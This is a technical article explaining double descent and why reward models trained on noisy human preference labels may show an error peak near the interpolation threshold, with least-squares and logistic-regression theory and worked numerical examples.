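# Double descent under label noise and reward models trained on noisy human preferences

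## Reward models, noisy preference labels and the interpolation threshold

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, so that the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one, and then use the scores to train a language model or filter its output. The comparisons are noisy because people misread, change their minds and disagree with one another. In many datasets, a sizeable share of the labels go against what most people would choose.

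In double descent, error on new data falls as models grow, rises to a peak at about the size where a model can only just fit all of its training labels, and then falls again at larger sizes. Wrong labels make the peak higher. Reward models are large networks trained on noisy labels, so they seem susceptible to such a peak in error.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training language models towards qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring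 responses more likely. The reward model stands in for human judges, who could not read that many responses, so its mistakes enter the language model's training signal.

Most reward models are language models in which a small linear layer replaces the usual output layer. This layer converts the network's internal representation at the end of a response into a single number. They are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred.

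To get from scores to preferences, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that item A beats item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, the probability depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

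The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and wider gaps give more reliable preferences. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores' zero point is arbitrary.

Training then minimises the pairwise logistic loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, a method statisticians understand well.

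Suppose a reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. If the label records A as preferred, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If it records B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. With a gap of 4, the loss is only 0.02 if the label records A, but 4.02 if it records B. As the gap widens, the loss on a label that contradicts the model grows almost in proportion, and its share of the total loss grows too. Once the model ranks the easy pairs correctly, most of the remaining loss comes from pairs whose labels disagree with it, and further training mainly reduces the loss on those pairs.

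Sometimes the labels on those pairs are the problem. If 70% of people prefer A, the best possible gap is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the average loss at that gap is 0.61, the lowest any model can achieve on fresh judgements of this pair. But a dataset often holds only one label per pair, and a flexible enough model can push the loss on that label as close to zero as its training allows by making the gap enormous in whichever direction the label points.

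### Where the noise comes from

Label noise here means training labels that differ from the correct or majority answer. In preference data it has at least three sources: comparisons between nearly equal options, annotators' mistakes and lasting disagreement between people.

In a close call, the two responses are about equally good, so the label is inherently a coin toss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found such pairs by training ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaging the gap between the two responses' scores. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of chat comparisons. In one pair, a user had asked for help with an outdoor running routine. The first response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, the second asked what kind of program they were looking for, and the average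 gap was 0.0027. An annotator had to choose one, and the dataset records that choice in the same format as a choice between a good answer and a dangerous one.

A person's slight preference for one response seems to be a poor guide to what that person will prefer a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot responses to their own past queries, and ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may be ties rather than reversals, because the scale also offered "about the same".

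Other labels are mistakes that a more careful annotator would have avoided. In about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs, the ten reward models of Wang and colleagues on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had been trained on those labels. The researchers also had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly supported that label, 54.4% of pairs with a score gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly opposed it. Many labels in that last group are probably errors, though GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases. Carelessness is not rare in annotation. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across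 four language tasks.

Some disagreement persists even when annotators read carefully, because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged every pair. Not counting pairs on which they had only slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples of disputed pairs that the researchers read, length was the most common cause of disagreement. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and which is better depends on how much the reader wanted to read. Unclear prompts, formatting and refusals also split people. Factual errors and broken outputs played a part in only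 14% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Tighter procedures do not remove this source of noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data with human verification, still lists subtle differences of tone and varying expectations about safety among the causes of uncertain labels.

Xu and Jurgens distinguish random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn if it were given the annotator's identity. A standard reward model gives each response one score and has no input about the annotator, so a population that splits 60 to 40 over long answers affects its training in the same way as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The loss function treats annotator mistakes, differences in preference and close calls alike. Better annotators reduce mistakes, and more labels per pair show which response the majority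 prefers, but no remedy makes close calls clear.

### How often people agree

Wang and colleagues put agreement among annotators at about 0.6 to 0.7. That range comes from older measurements of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers and 72.6% among labellers at OpenAI. Newer figures fall both above and below it, and agreement seems to depend more on the task than on the year. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% among people judging 300 randomly chosen pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive just 56.0% of the time, not far above chance.

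Some published agreement figures are much higher, but they may come from filtered data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They computed it after keeping only the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs where even those three lay far apart. Zhang and colleagues found kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for the raw judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The rating scales and annotators also differ, so filtering need not explain the whole gap, but it surely explains a lot of it.

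We can estimate the share of wrong labels from an agreement rate if we assume that each annotator departs from the majority answer with the same probability e on every pair, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 63% corresponds to an e of about 25%, 72.6% to about 16%, and 80% to about 11%. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that noise is equal across pairs. Agreement of 63% would also result if 74% of pairs were coin tosses and everybody agreed on the other 26%.

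Real preference noise probably lies between those extremes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, stress that noise depends on the example, with ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement. They also ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. These figures are the program's estimates, not measured disagreement. If 48% of two-way labels were wrong, a model could learn almost nothing from them, so Cleanlab is probably counting many hard or disputed pairs as errors. Still, the estimates vary so much between datasets that no single noise rate describes "human preference data".

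### Fitting every label, right or wrong

Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. A reward model gets a pair wrong when it scores the response recorded as preferred below the other one. A model interpolates when its training error is zero, so it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which a given training procedure can reach zero training error.

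When preferences are noisy, the held-out labels are noisy too. If a fraction e of them are reversed at random, a model with true error t has a measured error of e + (1 − 2e)t. At e = 25%, a rise in true error from 10% to 30% is measured as a rise from 30% to 40%. Noise at this rate would therefore halve the measured height of any peak, making it easier to miss.

*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) splits a model's excess error into two parts. Approximation error arises because even the best model of a given kind cannot fully capture the true relationship, and it shrinks as models become more flexible. Estimation error arises because the training data are finite, and it tends to grow with flexibility because a more flexible model can fit more of the chance patterns in the sample. The sum of the two follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases.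 In the classical view, the best size is at the bottom of this curve, and a model that fits its training data perfectly is too flexible.

Deep learning researchers did not follow the advice. Lafon and Thomas give the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters trained on 1.2 million images. Networks like it had far more parameters than training examples and could fit their training data almost perfectly, yet they worked better on new images than smaller networks did.

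The double descent curve puts both observations on one graph. Test error follows the classical U to the left of the interpolation threshold and rises to a peak near it. To the right, where every model can fit all the labels, test error falls again, often below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern in 2018 and proposed that it was general, demonstrating it on decision trees, two-layer neural networks and a simple random-features model. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier had noticed similar behaviour in a particular linear model in 1989, and Opper, Advani and Saxe, and Spigler and colleagues had also described versions of it before it had a name.

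*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) offers an intuition for why test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is only just able to fit its training data. An exact formula supports this intuition for linear models. At the threshold, effectively only one setting of the parameters fits all the training data. If some labels are wrong, fitting them distorts the model and makes its predictions worse elsewhere. A much larger model has many settings that fit all the data, and ordinary training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels locally and leaves the overall pattern intact.

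### What counts as the size of a model

It is tempting to locate the threshold by counting parameters, and for simple linear models with a squared loss the count works: the threshold comes where there are as many parameters as training examples. For neural networks it fails, because a network with ample parameters may still not fit its data if training ends early. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of training examples on which it reaches, on average, close to zero training error:

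EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance, which they set to 0.1 in practice. The "training procedure" includes everything that turns data into a fitted model: the architecture, the optimiser, the number of steps and any regularisation. Their hypothesis compares this quantity with n, the number of training examples. When the quantity is well below or well above n, any change that raises it should lower test error. When it is close to n, the same change may raise or lower test error. The researchers rightly call the hypothesis informal, since they have no principled way to choose ε, no definition of "well below", and no theory of how wide the interval is where such a change may hurt.

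Under this definition, longer training raises a network's effective complexity because the same network can fit more examples, so a smaller network can reach the threshold. Label noise moves the threshold towards larger models, because the same network can then fit fewer examples in total. A reward model can cover thousands of correct labels with one regularity, such as accurate answers beating inaccurate ones, but it has to fit each reversed label as a separate exception. Noise also makes the peak in test error taller. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a flat stretch of test error grow into a clear peak as they randomly corrupted more of the labels used to train image classifiers.

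A peak in test error can therefore appear along three axes. The first to attract attention was model size, with the data and the length of training held fixed, and this is called model-wise double descent. The second is training time. A large enough network can cross the threshold during a single run, so that its test error falls, rises and falls again over successive epochs (passes through the training data). The third is the amount of data. More examples usually help, but they also make the whole training set harder to fit, so a model that was well past the threshold can end up right at it. For some translation models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that 4.5 times as much training data made test performance worse.

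Reward models can fit the noise in their preference labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, continued a few training runs for ten epochs and concluded from the loss curves that the model had memorised all of its preference pairs. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, reports that reward-model performance collapsed on a second pass through the data, and developers commonly stop after one epoch for this reason. Neither result covers a range of model sizes, and ordinary overfitting could produce both. Double descent makes the more specific prediction that if reward models of many sizes are trained on the same noisy preference pairs, each as close to zero loss as it will go, an intermediate size can perform much worse than both the smaller and the larger ones.

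## Least-squares theory: why error peaks when a model can just fit the noise

Linear regression is the simplest setting with an interpolation peak. For example, a model that predicts a label by multiplying the input by a single weight can fit one training example exactly, including any error in the label. If the input is 1 and the label is too high by 0.5, the fitted weight is also too high by 0.5. If the input is 0.1, the same label error makes the weight too high by 5. The model's prediction on a new input of 1 is then off by 5, ten times the original label error.

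### Small singular values

The same thing happens with many weights. Suppose the rows of a matrix X are n training examples, each with p numerical features. Any matrix stretches or shrinks space by separate amounts along a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts, called singular values, measure here how much the training inputs vary along each direction. Least squares divides the label noise in each direction by that direction's singular value, just as the one-weight model divided 0.5 by 0.1.

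Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, splits the fitted weights into two parts:

fitted weights = X⁺Xβ + X⁺η

Here β is the vector of true weights, η is the label noise, and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which reverses X as far as possible. The signal part, X⁺Xβ, is never longer than β, but the noise part, X⁺η, has no such limit. Its expected squared length is the noise variance times the sum of 1/(singular value)² over all the directions in the data, so one tiny singular value can dominate the sum.

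Random data have no tiny singular values when p and n are far apart, but the smallest one is close to zero when p and n are equal. This is because, if p − 1 examples already cover p − 1 directions well, one more random example will lie almost entirely in those directions, with only a small component in the remaining one. The model must set its weight for the remaining direction from that component alone. With 1,000 features, Nakkiran's approximation implies that the 501st example adds about 0.004 to the sum of the singular values' inverse squares, while the 991st adds about 10.

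With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit all the labels. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero ends at the set with the smallest norm, or sum of squared weights. Statisticians call this method ridgeless regression because it is the limit of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights) as the penalty shrinks to zero.

### The error curve

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the excess risk of ridgeless regression: the average squared gap between its prediction for a new input and the correct, noise-free value. In their simplest case the features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and n and p both grow large at a fixed ratio g = p/n. Write r² for the squared length of the true weights, which measures the strength of the signal, and s² for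 the variance of the label noise. The excess risk then approaches

s² g/(1 − g) when g < 1

r² (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g > 1

With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| g = p/n | Error from missed signal | Error from label noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
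| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1. The trained model's excess risk is higher than that when g is between 0.8 and 1.33.

Label noise causes the whole peak. If s² is zero, the noise column is zero, and the model recovers the true weights exactly below the threshold. Above the threshold, the error rises smoothly from zero because n examples span only n of the p directions. The smallest-norm solution puts no weight on the remaining directions, so it misses the signal there.

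Past the threshold, the noise term shrinks because the model can fit each wrong label using smaller weights on more features. The squared length of the fitted weights falls from 3.41 at g = 1.1 to 0.75 at g = 2, while that of the true weights is 1. Han and Xu (2026) made this idea precise in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*. They proved that the full statistical distribution of the ridgeless solution is like that of a ridge estimate with a positive penalty in a simpler problem, even though nobody added a penalty. For independent features of equal variance, their equation gives this implicit penalty a strength of g − 1, so it is almost absent just past the threshold and grows as the model gets wider.

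The implicit penalty eventually becomes too strong. In this example, the error past the threshold is lowest at g = 2 and then rises towards 1, because the model shrinks the signal along with the noise. Double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also stresses.

### More examples can make the error worse

The table compares models trained on different problems, so it doesn't show how model size affects error on a single problem. The formula holds r² fixed while g changes, and assumes that the model includes every relevant feature. Going from g = 0.5 to g = 2 at a fixed n therefore spreads the same total signal over four times as many features. The smallest model in the table looks best because its problem is the easiest.

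Holding r² fixed does make sense when the model stays the same and the number of examples changes. Nakkiran studied this case with 1,000 features, true weights of length 1 and a small noise variance of 0.01. The formula gives an excess risk of 0.51 with 500 examples, 0.19 with 900, 1.00 with 990, 0.10 with 1,100 and 0.01 with 2,000. Going from 900 to 990 examples therefore makes the excess risk about five times larger, even though the added examples are of the same quality. Simulations agree closely with the formula, and the measured error peaks where the number of examples equals the number of features.

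Error falls up to 900 examples because each new example reveals a little more of the signal. It rises after that because each new example also adds a label that the model has to fit exactly, and there are fewer and fewer unused directions in which to fit it. A single comparison between two sizes of preference dataset could therefore be misleading if one of them is near the threshold.

### Omitted features act as noise

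A realistic comparison of model sizes keeps the problem fixed and lets larger models use more of the relevant features. Hastie and colleagues call this the misspecified case, since every model omits some of those features. Let κ be the share of the signal that the model's p features carry. If the omitted features are independent of the included ones, their effects act like random errors in the labels. The earlier formula still applies, with signal r²κ in place of r² and noise s² + r²(1 − κ) in place of s². The omitted signal r²(1 − κ) is also added directly to the error, because the model cannot predict it for new inputs.

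This gives a peak even when every label is correct. Suppose that r² = 1 and that the omitted share of the signal falls with model size as 1/(1 + g)², one of the decay rates that the researchers' formula allows. The excess risk is then:

| g = p/n | Clean labels | Label noise of variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 2.77 | 5.02 |
| 1.1 | 2.56 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

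Both columns show the full double descent curve, and in both the best model is beyond the threshold. Label noise nearly doubles the error near the peak and makes the best model size larger. But when the noise is at least as strong as the signal, ridgeless regression beyond the threshold never does better than predicting zero.

A small reward model might be unable to represent some of what makes one answer better than another, such as a subtle factual mistake. Labels that depend on that mistake would then act like random noise in the fit, even if every annotator was right. More careful annotation would therefore lower the error peak but might not remove it.

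The error also depends on how the features relate to each other. Hastie and colleagues also analysed a model in which a few hidden factors determine the label and each feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. Adding features then helps average out the measurement noise, so beyond the threshold the error keeps falling as the model grows, without the later rise seen in the tables above. Large neural networks have many internal features that overlap heavily, so they seem closer to this model than to one with thousands of unrelated features.

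Some features produce no error peak. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) compares random projections of the input with a linear echo state network, a recurrent network in which only the output layer is trained. Random projections show a clear peak, but the recurrent network does not, because the influence of older inputs fades so fast that most of its features contribute almost nothing. The peak depends on the effective number of independent features, which in this network stays well below the number of examples, so the network cannot fit all the labels.

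### When fitting the noise does little harm

A model can sometimes fit every wrong label and still predict almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for ridgeless regression. The inputs must vary a lot in a modest number of directions and hardly at all in a very large number of others.

Test error peaks near the threshold because the training inputs, by chance, vary little along some direction, while new inputs vary along it as much as along any other. A large weight error along that direction ruins predictions. The same weight error has little effect along a weak direction, where new inputs hardly vary either.

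Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001. Each example has a nearly unique pattern across the weak directions. The model can fit a label that is wrong by 0.5 by adjusting its weights along that pattern. A new input overlaps with the pattern so little that its prediction typically changes by less than 0.002. If all 1,000 labels have errors of this size with random signs, their combined effect on a new prediction is typically about 0.05.

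Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version. Up to constant factors, the damage from label noise is

s² (k/n + n/R)

where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones, calculated as the square of their total variance divided by the sum of their squared variances. The k/n part is the ordinary cost of estimating k weights from n noisy examples. The n/R part is the cost of hiding the noise in the weak directions. In the example these are 0.01 each. A further condition requires the total variance of all directions to be small compared with n, given a largest variance of 1, since otherwise the model would lose too much of the signal.

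*Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) summarises a related result that splits the smallest-norm solution into one component that predicts and another that only fits the leftover noise. The second component adds little error if the variances of the weaker directions decline slowly.

If the number of directions is infinite and their variances follow a fixed pattern, benign overfitting requires the variances to decline at a very particular rate. It is much easier to achieve with a finite number of directions that far exceeds the number of examples. In both cases, it describes models well beyond the threshold. Bartlett and colleagues show that when p = n and the variances are equal, the error from noise stays above a fixed level however much data there is. Benign overfitting therefore helps explain why very large models can recover, but it does not protect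 models near the peak from noise.

### Unusually bad training sets

The formulas so far describe average or typical error. A developer who trains one model on one dataset might also care how bad an unlucky draw could be. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, studied this question for ridgeless regression. For a fixed number of features and examples, they found that the probability of an excess risk above some large value x falls roughly in proportion to

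x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2)

When p = n, making x a hundred times larger reduces the probability that the error exceeds x only tenfold, so the average error is infinite. When p and n differ by five, the same change reduces the probability by a factor of a million. Zhu and Lu checked the exponents with 200,000 simulated datasets per setting, in which the smaller of the two dimensions was six. They measured −0.495, −1.014, −2.105 and −3.290, close to the predicted −0.5, −1, −2 and −3. In the worst cases, almost all of the error came from a single near-zero eigenvalue (a squared singular value, up to scaling), which is the mechanism behind the peak.

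In a linear model, no choice of weights that fits every label exactly avoids the peak. All such weights have the same component in the span of the training inputs, and that component contains the full noise term. A fixed ridge penalty lowers the peak because it stops the method from dividing by numbers close to zero.

For large datasets, heavy tails probably matter little in practice unless p and n are nearly equal. At a fixed ratio g, the probability of an error well above its typical value shrinks roughly as exp(−|1 − g| n log n / 2) for ridgeless regression and as exp(−cn²) for ridge regression, where c is a positive constant. The ridgeless probability is far larger, but it is already around e^(−3450) when g = 2 and n = 1,000. Heavy tails are a much better reason to worry about small datasets and models at the threshold than about large interpolating models in general.

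### Committing to a single fit

The singular-value account applies only to linear models. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, looked for the cause of the peak in a wider range of models. They used the logarithmic loss, which generalizes the pairwise logistic loss. It equals the length of the message needed to record the correct outcome in a code built from the model's probabilities, so bad predictions mean poor compression.

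They bounded the excess test loss of the best-fitting model by a sum of four terms:

- the change in the model's excess loss when the closest distribution that the model class can represent replaces the true one;
- the unavoidable worst-case cost of not knowing the right parameters in advance;
- the extra cost of starting from an imperfect prior, meaning an initial weighting of the possible parameter settings;
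- the cost of using only the best-fitting parameters instead of averaging the predictions of many plausible settings.

The error from not knowing the right parameters can only grow as the set of possible models expands, so it cannot explain why total error falls again after the peak. Cheng and Spiegel suspected that the error from using a single fit was responsible. To test this, they trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones. They compared ordinary training with an average over networks sampled by a noisy training method, which approximates the average over plausible parameter settings.

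With 20% of labels replaced, the ordinary networks had a clear peak in test loss, while the average had no pronounced peak. With all labels replaced, the best possible prediction is a probability of one tenth for every class, which gives a loss of 2.303. At width 14, near the peak, the average achieved this loss, while the ordinary networks had a mean loss of 8.659 because they had fitted random labels and made confident, wrong predictions on new examples. A network can represent the best prediction by giving all classes equal probability, so limited capacity cannot explain the gap.

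This fits the linear theory well. In linear regression with normally distributed noise and a normal prior, averaging over the plausible weights gives the ridge solution, which avoids the extreme weights of a single exact fit. However, the four-term sum is only an upper bound, and Cheng and Spiegel did not show that it is close to the true loss of a deep network. The experiments support the view that the error added by relying on a single fit is a major contributor to the peak, but they do not prove that it is always the main one.

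### How far the theory reaches

The peak has been proved for analytically tractable models, including linear regression and random-feature models. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, says that a complete theory beyond these models "remains elusive". A reward model differs in several ways from the models covered by the least-squares results.

The formulas assume fixed features, but these can be nonlinear. Hastie and colleagues obtained the same limiting error for features from a one-layer network with random weights and a suitable activation function. But training a reward model usually changes the features as well as the weights on them, and the researchers warn that this could significantly alter how an interpolating model behaves. The linear theory can approximate a very wide network whose parameters barely move during training. Even then, the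 theorem of Bartlett and colleagues does not directly apply, because such a network's features violate the theorem's independence conditions.

A parameter count does not locate a neural network's threshold, so it is also unclear what to use as p. If a developer froze a language model and trained only a linear scoring layer with 4,096 inputs on 50,000 preference pairs, g would be about 0.08, far below the threshold. If the developer instead trained all of the model's billions of parameters, counting them all as p would put g far above it.

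The theory also describes training that runs until it converges, whereas many reward models train for only one epoch.

Squared error rises when scores are too large, while a reward model's accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. If the features are normally distributed, a linear model ranks a share 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly, where ρ is the correlation between its scores and the true ones. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, as in the first table, ridgeless regression would rank 85% of pairs correctly at g = 0.5, 69% at g = 0.9, 66% at g = 1.1 and 70% at g = 2. Accuracy falls to 50% at the threshold but is back to 56% at g = 1.01. From g = 2 to g = 1.1, squared error more than triples, while accuracy drops by only about four percentage points. A peak in squared error can therefore correspond to a much smaller and narrower dip in ranking accuracy, which an experiment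 with a few model sizes could easily miss.

The least-squares threshold lies at p = n because the model has to match n exact numbers. A preference label only records which of two responses should score higher. A linear model can satisfy n such labels with fewer than n features, so the pairwise logistic loss has a different threshold.

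## Logistic-loss theory: where the peak falls for pairwise comparisons

Suppose a developer freezes a language model and trains only the linear layer that turns its internal features into a score. Write f(A) for the features of response A, w for the trained weights and b for a constant. The score of A is then w·f(A) + b, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The constant drops out of the gap between two scores:

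score of A − score of B = w·(f(A) − f(B))

Training this layer is therefore logistic regression without an intercept. Each preference pair is one example, and its input is the difference between the two feature vectors. Features that depend only on the prompt also cancel, because both responses share them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses reward models built on a language model's embeddings as logistic regression with an antisymmetric structure. Swapping the two responses reverses both the gap and the label, so the loss stays the same.

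### Fitting signs instead of numbers

For each pair, z is the difference vector pointing from the rejected response to the chosen one. A reward model with weights w fits the pair's label when w·z is positive. To fit every label, the same w must make w·z positive for all n pairs, which is possible only if all n vectors lie on the same side of some plane through the origin. Statisticians call such data linearly separable.

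Each equation in least squares removes one degree of freedom, while an inequality only rules out the weight vectors on the wrong side of a hyperplane, so p weights can satisfy more than p inequalities.

A model that gives each response a single score cannot separate some sets of labels, however large it is. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the three difference vectors add up to zero, so no weights can make all three gaps positive. The same is true when two people give opposite labels to one pair. A dataset with conflicting labels for the same pair therefore has no interpolation threshold. There usually is a threshold when each pair has one label and no response appears in more than one pair.

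### Cover's counting result

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many pairs p features can separate when each label is a fair coin toss, by counting the sets of labels that a linear model can produce. With two features and four pairs, for example, the difference vectors are four points in a plane, and each choice of weights defines a line through the origin with a "preferred" side. As the line turns through a full circle, it passes each point twice, and one label changes each time. It therefore produces 8 of the 16 possible sets of labels, so random labels are separable half the time.

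In general, the number of separable sets of labels is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula requires that no p of the vectors lie in a common plane through the origin, which holds for almost any continuous features. Dividing by the 2ⁿ possible sets of labels gives the probability that random labels are separable. It equals the chance of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

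With 4,096 features and 8,192 pairs, the probability of separability equals the chance of fewer than 4,096 heads in 8,191 fair coin tosses, which is exactly one half. It is 98% with 8,000 pairs and about 1% with 8,400. As n and p grow, the transition gets narrower relative to n, and it always comes at n = 2p. A model trained with squared loss would need twice as many features, 8,192, to fit the same 8,192 labels exactly.

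### Signal moves the threshold

Real preference labels depend partly on the features, so weights close to the true ones already fit most of them. The same number of features can therefore separate more pairs, and the threshold p/n falls below 1/2, its value for random labels.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out how far it falls when the features are normally distributed and the labels follow a logistic model. Let V be the true score gap of a random pair, divided by its standard deviation and counted as positive when the label agrees with it. Let Z be an independent standard normal variable. The threshold is

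smallest value, over all t, of the average of max(0, Z − tV)²

With coin-toss labels, V is negative as often as it is positive, so the best choice is t = 0. The average is then half the variance of Z, which gives Cover's 1/2. When the labels carry signal, V is mostly positive, and subtracting a multiple of V lowers the average.

The only thing about the true weights that matters here is the standard deviation of the true score gap, which measures signal strength. The formula gives these values:

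| Signal strength | Two people agree | Labels that go against the better response | Threshold p/n | Pairs at the threshold with 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 8,192 |
| 1 | 59% | 33% | 0.44 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 0.34 | 11,900 |
| 4 | 82% | 13% | 0.22 | 18,500 |

Published agreement rates for preference data mostly fall between the second and fourth rows, so a threshold of roughly 0.2 to 0.45 seems plausible for a linear reward head. The head in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.08, so it could fit every label only if the labels were much less noisy than any in the table.

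Candès and Sur also proved that the threshold is the same with or without an intercept and does not depend on correlations among the features. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the data became separable where the formula predicted. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions and to other models of binary labels.

Label noise pushes the threshold back up. Huang and Yang (2020), in *Large scale analysis of generalization error in learning*, derived a version of the formula that allows any increasing relationship between the true gap and the probability of a label, so it covers labels flipped at random. If the signal strength is 2, flipping a quarter of the labels raises the threshold from 0.34 to 0.47, and 4,096 features can separate only about 8,700 pairs instead of 11,900. Their threshold also applies to other losses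 that shrink towards zero as the predicted gap widens in the right direction, including the smooth and hinge-shaped losses used for support vector machines, because all of these losses can approach zero on the training set exactly when the data are separable.

### Classification error near the threshold

*A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) calculates the test error on both sides of this threshold. It assumes that the features are normally distributed and that gradient descent on the logistic loss runs until it converges.

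Below the threshold, the weights settle at a finite minimum of the loss. Above it, there is no minimum, because doubling any weights that separate the data lowers the loss. The weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest training gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. This direction is the counterpart of the smallest-norm solution in ridgeless regression, because it is also the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1.

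Only the direction of the weights affects which response scores higher. In both regimes, the share of new labels that the model gets wrong is the probability that

V + ρH < 0

where H is an independent standard normal variable and V is defined as before, but using only the part of the true gap that the model's features can express. Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, call ρ the effective noise. It compares the random part of the fitted weights with the part that points in the true direction. At ρ = 0 the model does as well as its features allow, and as ρ grows its predictions approach coin tosses.

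For squared loss, their formulas for ρ are explicit. With g = p/n, and c for the correlation between the labels (coded as +1 and −1) and the part of the true gap that the features express, they reduce to

ρ² = (1/c² − 1) g/(1 − g) when g < 1

ρ² = (g²/c² − 2g + 1)/(g − 1) when g > 1

The factor g/(1 − g) also appears in the ridgeless formula. Both expressions become infinite as g approaches 1, so a classifier trained with squared loss has a test error of exactly 1/2 at p = n, however strong the signal is.

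With logistic loss, by contrast, ρ stays finite at the threshold and equals 1/t for the t that minimises the expression in the threshold formula. Putting this into the error formula shows that, just past the threshold, the share of new labels the model gets wrong equals the threshold ratio. This ratio is below 1/2 whenever the features carry any signal, so the model can still predict preferences better than chance.

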